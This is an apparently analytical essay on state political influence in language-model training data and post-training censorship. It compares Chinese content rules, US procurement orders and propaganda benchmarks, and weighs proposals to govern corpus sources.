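In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for political censorship in Qwen 2.5. They trained a reference model to imitate another model's internal activity on harmless questions, then looked for questions on which the two still differed. Like Bladon and Bent's results, their comparison of Qwen 2.5's base and chat versions was consistent with Alibaba having added political sensitivity in post-training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai do not claim that Alibaba intended it.

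If censorship comes mostly from post-training, others should be able to remove it from downloadable models. Interpretic edited Qwen's weights, and the number of censored answers fell from 98 to 4, though Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model derived from it answered that the evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

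Removing the political lean from a Chinese model doesn't always work. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance of opinion. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen lean less towards Beijing but that the original lean can reappear. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is neither a mask over a neutral model nor a fixed part of its nature.

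The rules on answers seem to have the larger visible effect, but the rules on data can also do harm. A post-trained refusal is easy to notice, and a researcher can ask again in English. If a developer drops a newspaper under the 5 per cent rule, the model will lack what the newspaper reported, and no later edit to its weights will restore that.

The public learns very little about these corpora. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI may therefore have influenced a Chinese model unintentionally, as Chinese state media seem to have influenced American ones.

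### What sellers must show the US government

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
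- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order defines diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings.

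The second principle prohibits only what a developer does intentionally. If an American model describes the Chinese government favourably because its training data contained scripted news, its developer hasn't broken that principle. The model might still fail the truth-seeking principle, which applies regardless of intent.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary document (known as a model, system or data card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

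An agency may also ask for more. Its optional questions can cover:

- anything the developer did in pretraining or post-training that affects how factual the answers are
- system prompts, content filters and the results of tests for political bias
- any training or development that took place outside the United States, and where
- any changes made to comply with another government's regulations

The American rules come closest to addressing the training corpus through data cards, which may describe the training data. But OMB notes that sellers rarely supply all three types of card, so an agency may receive a model card and learn little about the data. Neither the order nor the memo limits what a corpus may contain or requires anyone to search it for foreign state media.

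The question about other governments' regulations would be useful for a Chinese model whose developer had to follow the Interim Measures. It would miss an American model that had learned the same views from Chinese newspapers, because its developer changed nothing to please Beijing. The memo also exempts models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence. An agency that downloads one is supposed to check it first, but it has no seller to question. (Other federal rules may stop it from using a Chinese model at all.)

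In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to answer, because a developer can choose the questions on which its model looks neutral. Requiring independent tests would create another problem, since someone in government would have to write the questions.

### Testing Chinese models for Party narratives

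The US government runs its own political tests on Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for foreign influence arising from their use.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

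"Four times as many" is therefore still a fairly small share of DeepSeek's answers. In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures can't be compared with those for DeepSeek V3.1. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost.

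These tests can't separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training either, and they cover only one government's narratives. A Chinese agency could test American models for Washington's talking points in the same way, and might find them too. The commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to want independent tests as well. Ozerov's tests broadly support CAISI's conclusion that Chinese models lean further towards Beijing, though the results vary a lot between models.

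### How the two systems compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who offers generative AI to the mainland public | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| Political standard | Core Socialist Values and a list of prohibited content | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Limits on the corpus | A 5% limit for each source, then filtering | None |
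| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct or suspend the service, penalties under other laws, prosecution for crimes | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
| Publishing a model that does not comply | Illegal as a service to the mainland public; research that does not serve the public is exempt | Legal, including selling it to everyone else |

The American order states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. A developer that ignores the order loses only federal customers, whereas a Chinese developer that ignores China's rules can lose its whole domestic market. The Chinese rules also cover services run from abroad, and Article 20 lets the authorities use technical measures against those that break them.

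American companies are also better placed to challenge their government in court. The order gives outsiders no new right to sue over it, but a seller can contest the termination of its contract, and American developers have sued governments before, as xAI did over California's disclosure law. A Chinese company can in principle challenge an administrative penalty, but it would be asking courts that work under the Party's leadership to rule against one of the Party's political requirements.

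The American system isn't neutral, though, because the order names one ideology to keep out, which the president's opponents are more likely to favour, and the agencies that judge compliance answer to the same president. A developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of its model might also change the one it sells to the public. The order reduces the pressure to change models by letting sellers meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the system prompt. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the order has changed any model's answers.

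### Whether reaching the corpus makes anyone answerable

The Chinese standard places its duties on developers and deployers, and requires them to inspect each source of training data. This disproves the strongest version of the blind-spot claim, which is that AI governance can't reach influence through training text because its duties fall on developers and deployers. Western legislators could also have required developers to check their sources for political content, though free speech is a good reason not to.

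Developers must remove prohibited text, but neither the Interim Measures nor the standard places any duty on the Publicity Department, which scripts much of the political news that remains. The Chinese state can therefore add text to the corpus through newspapers and have developers remove other text. This is agenda-setting power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. Developers may exclude a site that reports too many grievances, and the model's users may never learn that those grievances exist.

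The legal rules are still arguably better than informal pressure. Anyone can read the standard and its figures. Developers must keep records of where their text came from, and Article 19 requires them to explain their data to inspectors, which is more than most Western regulators can demand. Users can also complain about a service that breaks the rules, but they have no similar way to complain about the Pravda network.

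But companies owe these duties to the state. Inspectors must keep any commercial and state secrets they learn confidential, and a user who complains that a chatbot repeated a false official claim has to take the complaint to the government that made the claim. The rules write the state's influence over models into law without making the state accountable to users for that influence. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the technical methods carry a similar risk, because the training that makes a model helpful and harmless can also make it conform to a government's political views. Its example is a chatbot that China's internet regulator planned in 2024, with guidelines drawn partly from Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

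Some parts of the Chinese standard affect the training data without prescribing opinions. Developers must record where they collected text, respect robots.txt and check their models for backdoors. A democracy could adopt these requirements without the list of prohibited content. But they would do little about scripted news, because a state newspaper's articles have a known and lawful source, and the newspaper usually lets crawlers collect them.

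## Proposals to govern the sources of training data

China makes developers check each source of a corpus against a list of forbidden political content. Western researchers have also proposed ways to govern the sources, mostly without such a list. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) describe 15 mechanisms to stop models from learning dangerous skills, such as designing biological weapons. They assign these mechanisms to the producers of data, the archives that collect it, the vendors that sell it and the developers that train on it. Several of the mechanisms work poorly against political slant.

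### Fifteen mechanisms for a different danger

Five of the mechanisms are the paper's main recommendations, and ten had already been used or studied to some extent. The table covers the five main recommendations and two of the ten.

| Mechanism | Who acts, and when | Effect on political influence | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Publishers mark text before a crawl, and developers exclude it | Keeps out text whose publisher wants it out | Not in the EU, Californian or Chinese rules |
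| Mandatory filtering | Developers, before training | Removes whatever the authorities list | China's standard, with a political list |
| Mandatory reporting | Developers and vendors, to a government auditor | Lets the auditor search for state text | Partly in the EU, where the AI Office can demand a description of the data |
| Data security | Developers and archives, while storing data | Makes it harder to tamper with a finished corpus | EU law requires protection for the largest models, less clearly for their data |
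| Customer checks | Vendors, at the time of sale | Very little | Not in the EU, Californian or Chinese rules |
| Attribution by crawlers | Archives, during the crawl | Shows where a copy was found, but not who wrote it | Common Crawl records web addresses |
| Extra weight for "beneficial" data | Anyone in the chain | Can counter a slant or create one | Some developers do this by choice |

A canary token is a random string that a publisher puts in a page and registers with a regulator. Developers would scan for registered strings and drop the pages that contain them. This would suit a laboratory that doesn't want models to learn its work on viruses. A state news agency has no reason to mark its articles, but independent newspapers might mark theirs, which would increase the agency's share of the remaining training data.

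A regulator could use customer checks to learn which developers buy sensitive data. But tracing political influence requires knowing who supplied the text, and state media usually give their text away, so there is usually no sale to check.

The last mechanism in the table, "differential data spread", includes having producers write large amounts of beneficial text. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of "good stories" about advanced AI, and Tice and colleagues later showed that such text can work. But the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party could also describe its own scripts as beneficial text produced in bulk.

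Reporting requirements would help most, because an auditor with access to a corpus could search it for state-scripted articles, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX, instead of inferring its contents from phrases a model can complete. Hausenloy and colleagues would limit the requirement to large developers. They cite California's SB 1047 as existing regulation with a similar threshold, but the governor vetoed that bill in September 2024.

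### Auditing an archive that many developers share

Because so many corpora start from Common Crawl, one audit of the archive could save each developer from doing its own. A university or library could compare every page in a release with known state articles and publish an index of the matches. Developers would then decide what to do with the matching pages. The index would help them find copies on unrelated websites, which a list of official addresses misses.

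The index would contain mistakes. Waight and colleagues' two assistants found error rates of 5 and 14 per cent among the weakest matches. At those rates, a million such entries would include between 50,000 and 140,000 wrong ones. Propagandists could also read the index and reword any text listed in it.

Filtering Common Crawl's archive would be riskier than indexing it. DFRLab could count the Pravda network's pages only because the archive had kept them, and historians will want them too. Filtering the archive would also affect most open corpora at once, so a mistaken or biased filter there would do far more damage than one developer's filter.

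### Publishing how answers differ by language

Outsiders can test a finished model without seeing its training data. In 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state research institute, released a benchmark for resistance to Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute tested 60 models with 75 questions in three languages. The questions cover 14 propaganda narratives and use neutral, biased or manipulative wording. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the model repeated the Russian position.

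Unlike most tests of the Pravda network, this one gave the models no web search, so it measures the models themselves. It doesn't show whether a weak result came from the corpus or from post-training.

Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda. In a separate test described by the Kyiv Independent, DeepSeek, a Chinese model like Qwen, used Kremlin terms in 29 per cent of its Russian-language answers. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of how its models handle Russian claims. Qwen's good result also does not mean that it resists Beijing's claims.

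An obvious weakness of the ranking is that a Claude model scored the answers. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks propaganda, validated the scoring, but repeating it with another company's model would be a useful check. The narratives are also all Russian, so a model that rejected everything Moscow says, including the true parts, might score well.

The institute publishes its scores and methods on a leaderboard, the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so others can look for such problems. The leaderboard's overall score is less helpful, because it averages up to six tests, most of them about other abilities. A model that scored 95 on five tests and 35 on propaganda would have an overall score of

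$$\frac{5 \times 95 + 35}{6} = 85$$

and a model that never took the propaganda test would lose nothing for missing it. A government that chooses models for schools should look at the propaganda score, in the language the pupils use.

Publishing results can put pressure on a company that Estonia cannot regulate on its own. The Decoder points out that Mistral was negotiating a €3 billion funding round when the results came out.

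The best comparison by language for chatbots that search the web is a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises. The study collected 18,263 answers to 54 questions before and after Latvia's election in October 2026. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Latvian.

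A similar study in Sweden found such sources in 20.9 per cent of answers in Russian but in under 1 per cent of answers in Arabic and Somali, so the problem does not extend to minority languages in general. In the Latvian study, the Pravda network supplied only 1 per cent of the hostile citations, far fewer than openly Russian institutions such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik.

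An answer that cites a hostile source can still be true, and most of the checkable facts were right. Claude described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's election commission, although Latvian officials publish the same information.

### Labels of origin that survive copying

The Riga researchers want companies to label state-controlled sources. Only 5.4 per cent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. A chatbot's operator could fix this for cited pages by keeping a list of state-controlled outlets and having the chatbot display the label whenever it cites one.

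Training text is harder to label because the label has to stay with the text every time it is copied. A disclosure at the foot of a page may be lost when the text is first extracted, and a hidden string disappears when someone copies only a paragraph. Matching the wording against known state articles works better because it identifies the source from the words themselves.

The developer would also have to keep the label during training, perhaps by putting the source's name at the start of each document. This would be meant to teach the model that the water ministry calls the dam a success, rather than that the dam is a success. Someone would have to test whether the model still attributes the claim to the ministry after post-training.

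### Paying for other text

Labeling training data better doesn't add reporting that the corpus lacks. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends avoiding "monocultures" of training data and running collections as libraries do, with documented holdings and regular revision. In one of Washington's examples, a model may describe an outdated unemployment law because the old version appears in more documents than the new one, which shows why volume is a bad measure of importance.

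Estonia has started a similar effort. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), in *Advancing Language Resources*, report that the Institute of the Estonian Language had collected 8.03 billion words by November 2025, towards a target of 15 billion. The full collection would be only 0.15 per cent of a 10-trillion-word corpus, but it could be a large share of the Estonian text in that corpus. A model's answers in Estonian probably depend heavily on that text.

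Governments could also pay newspapers to open their archives to crawlers, or fund reporting on subjects that only state media cover. The data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe are one reason to do so. A government that pays for journalism can reward friendly newspapers, so it would need rules like those on state advertising in the European Media Freedom Act.

### Utility regulation and where data comes from

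Cohen considers whether governments should regulate large datasets as they regulate electricity or water. Public-utility law mainly controls prices and access, so an electricity regulator can require fair prices whether the power comes from coal or a dam. Applied to training data, such law might make X or Reddit sell posts to every developer on fair terms. This would help small developers who can't afford exclusive deals, but it wouldn't change the content of the posts.

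For the question of inputs, Cohen turns to environmental law, which removes some hazardous chemicals from the supply chain at the point of manufacture. She suggests restrictions on three kinds of data:

- data that platforms generate by tracking what holds users' attention
- data from paid promotional content
- data from coordinated inauthentic activity, such as networks of fake accounts

The restriction on paid promotion would cover Clock Tower X's websites, and the ban on inauthentic activity might cover the Pravda network. Neither clearly covers a Chinese newspaper that openly prints a government script. These rules are attractive because a regulator could apply them by checking how someone produced a text, without judging its opinions. But the restriction on paid promotion would also cover a health ministry's vaccination campaign. Bad examples can also be useful in training, unlike a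 chemical that is dangerous in any amount. The models that Tice and colleagues exposed to such examples were easier to correct afterwards.

Cohen also proposes mandatory disclosure of where data came from, publicly maintained datasets, and a ban on government purchases of AI built on distorted data. She sets aside the US First Amendment, which would be a serious obstacle to the supply-chain restrictions.

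### Four ways to treat a ministry's documents

Suppose a developer discovers the imbalance in the invented dam corpus, where the water ministry wrote 90 of the 100 documents and none mentions the villagers' deaths. It can delete the ministry's documents, give them less weight, label them or add competing sources. If each ministry document counts $w$ times as much as any other, and the developer adds $a$ new documents, the ministry's share of the training text is

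$$\frac{90w}{90w + 10 + a}$$

| Choice | Ministry's share | Effect on knowledge | Likely effect on stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete ($w = 0$) | 0% | Loses any electricity and irrigation figures that only the ministry published | The ten other documents decide it |
| Down-weight ($w = 1/9$) | 50% | Keeps repeated facts, may lose rare ones | Less favourable to the dam |
| Label | 90% | Keeps everything, and may add who made each claim | May still be favourable, but the model could attribute the praise |
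| Add 80 documents ($a = 80$) | 50% | Keeps everything, and adds the deaths if the new authors report them | Depends on the new authors |

The stances are predictions, because nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing all four. The 0 per cent figure is also optimistic, because copies may remain on other sites.

Deleting the ministry's text would harm the model's knowledge most. The model would be unable to explain the government's case to a resident, and the training data would still omit the deaths. Only adding text can correct that omission, but this is the slowest and most expensive option, and it fails if the ministry still keeps reporters out of the resettlement sites. A sensible developer would probably add what text it can, label the ministry's text, and then give less weight to near-identical copies. The last step requires no political judgement because it treats all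 repeated text the same way.

### What would an unslanted corpus contain?

To call a corpus slanted, a developer or regulator needs some idea of an unslanted one, and the obvious definitions conflict. Even a cut that sounds fair, such as reducing the ministry's share to 50 per cent, needs a reason for choosing that figure.

Equal space for both sides would give the water ministry half the space on the dam. But equal space would make a model worse if 90 accurate documents from a health ministry said that a vaccine works and ten from campaigners denied it. Space in proportion to public opinion might leave the water ministry with 90 per cent if most citizens like the dam, but they may like it because of years of ministry publicity. Another standard is what a free press would have written. This is closest to what critics of state media have in mind, but those articles don't exist, so someone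 has to guess their contents from other countries or periods. Evidence is the best standard for facts, such as whether villagers died, but it can't settle how a model should weigh their deaths against electricity for a city.

Whoever defines what must be filtered out gains the power that the proposals were meant to control. A ministry that publishes text has to compete with other publishers to influence a model, whereas an agency that sets a compulsory filter can remove a subject from every model it regulates. China's standard already includes a system for exercising this agenda-setting power. A democracy that built the same system to remove foreign propaganda would need to trust every later government to decide what is filtered.

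Hausenloy and colleagues propose that government safety agencies write the criteria for filtering training data. This is reasonable for instructions on making a pathogen, which few people want in a chatbot. It is harder to justify for political content, because people can have valid but conflicting views about what counts as harmful, as the paper concedes. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may need training on racist text to recognise and counter racism. It may need training on propaganda for the same reason.

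Even a list of state media involves judgement. In the Latvian study, 34.6 per cent of Russian answers cited a hostile source, but the share falls to 17.8 per cent if only sources owned by a hostile state are counted. Almost half of the flagged answers were therefore flagged only because the researchers judged a source to be under a state's influence. The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet that operates in Latvia and that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. They may well be right, but an outlet can follow those narratives without being directed by the Kremlin.

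Leaving the corpus alone is also a choice, because it accepts the 90 per cent that the ministry happened to reach. Cohen borrows the term "baseline hell" from three other legal scholars for the continuing dispute over which values AI output should encode. One of the experts Washington interviewed said, "There are no unbiased LLM responses."

None of the four main replies to this objection removes the need for judgement, but together they limit how much any one judge can do.

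One proposal is for universities, libraries and companies in different countries to each maintain a collection of training text, so that no single definition of balance governs every model. This works for English, but there may not be enough independent text in Turkmen for even one good collection.

A developer can publish its criteria for filtering sources and apply them to every publisher. Criteria based on editorial control are easier to check than criteria based on opinions, and they don't exclude independent public broadcasters, such as those that publish in Māori. Critics can dispute the Estonian institute's choice of narratives because its files are open, which they couldn't do if the filter were secret.

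Outside auditors could check whether a developer applied its own rule. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss proof-of-training-data, an emerging technique for verifying which datasets a developer used. It could expose a developer that published one corpus and trained on another, but it couldn't show that the published corpus was fair. Auditors chosen by one government would share that government's blind spots, so the government's critics should have access too.

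**Open post-training.** A developer can keep slanted text for the knowledge in it and shape the model's stance through published rules, such as Anthropic's constitution. People can dispute a written rule more easily than a deletion. But post-training can't supply reports missing from the training data, and a company still writes the rules. Safeguards added at this stage can also create the slant they are meant to prevent. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) examined whether chatbots' safeguards help suppress information that the Russian government considers harmful.

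The objection is therefore strongest against government-ordered deletion, and much weaker against added sources and labels. A misleading label does some harm, but a reader or auditor can still check it against the text, which is impossible once the text has been deleted.

### Foreign publishers and the return to the developer

Even with a fair definition of state media, Latvia's parliament couldn't make Russia's foreign ministry label its articles or write balanced ones. Latvia has jurisdiction over bb.lv, but press freedom leaves a democracy few grounds for punishing an outlet whose opinions resemble the Kremlin's. Together, limits on jurisdiction and protections for free speech put most of the important publishers beyond regulation.

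Even proposals that begin with data producers therefore tend to end with duties for developers, whom regulators can reach. Developers' choices also make a visible difference, at least in retrieval. In the Latvian study, Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5 per cent of its Russian answers and OpenAI's search service in 16.8 per cent. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped using Sputnik Latvia and the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Propastop suggests that a change in search or filtering may explain this. If so, the change required no cooperation from either outlet, though a trained model would be much slower to correct.

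Every government can issue such orders, however. If the EU may order developers to discount Russian outlets, Russia may order them to discount Ukrainian ones. A company that sells in both markets would then have to build separate models, leave one market or obey whichever government it fears more. Paying for independent text avoids this conflict because a government can do it without authority over anyone abroad.

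Hausenloy and colleagues, discussing synthetic data, also identify a gap in rules for developers. A model that the rules don't cover can generate training text for models they do cover. If people post a Chinese chatbot's answers on ordinary websites, a European developer may train on them even after excluding every Chinese newspaper. The developer would need to trace those answers to the chatbot and then find out what had shaped them.
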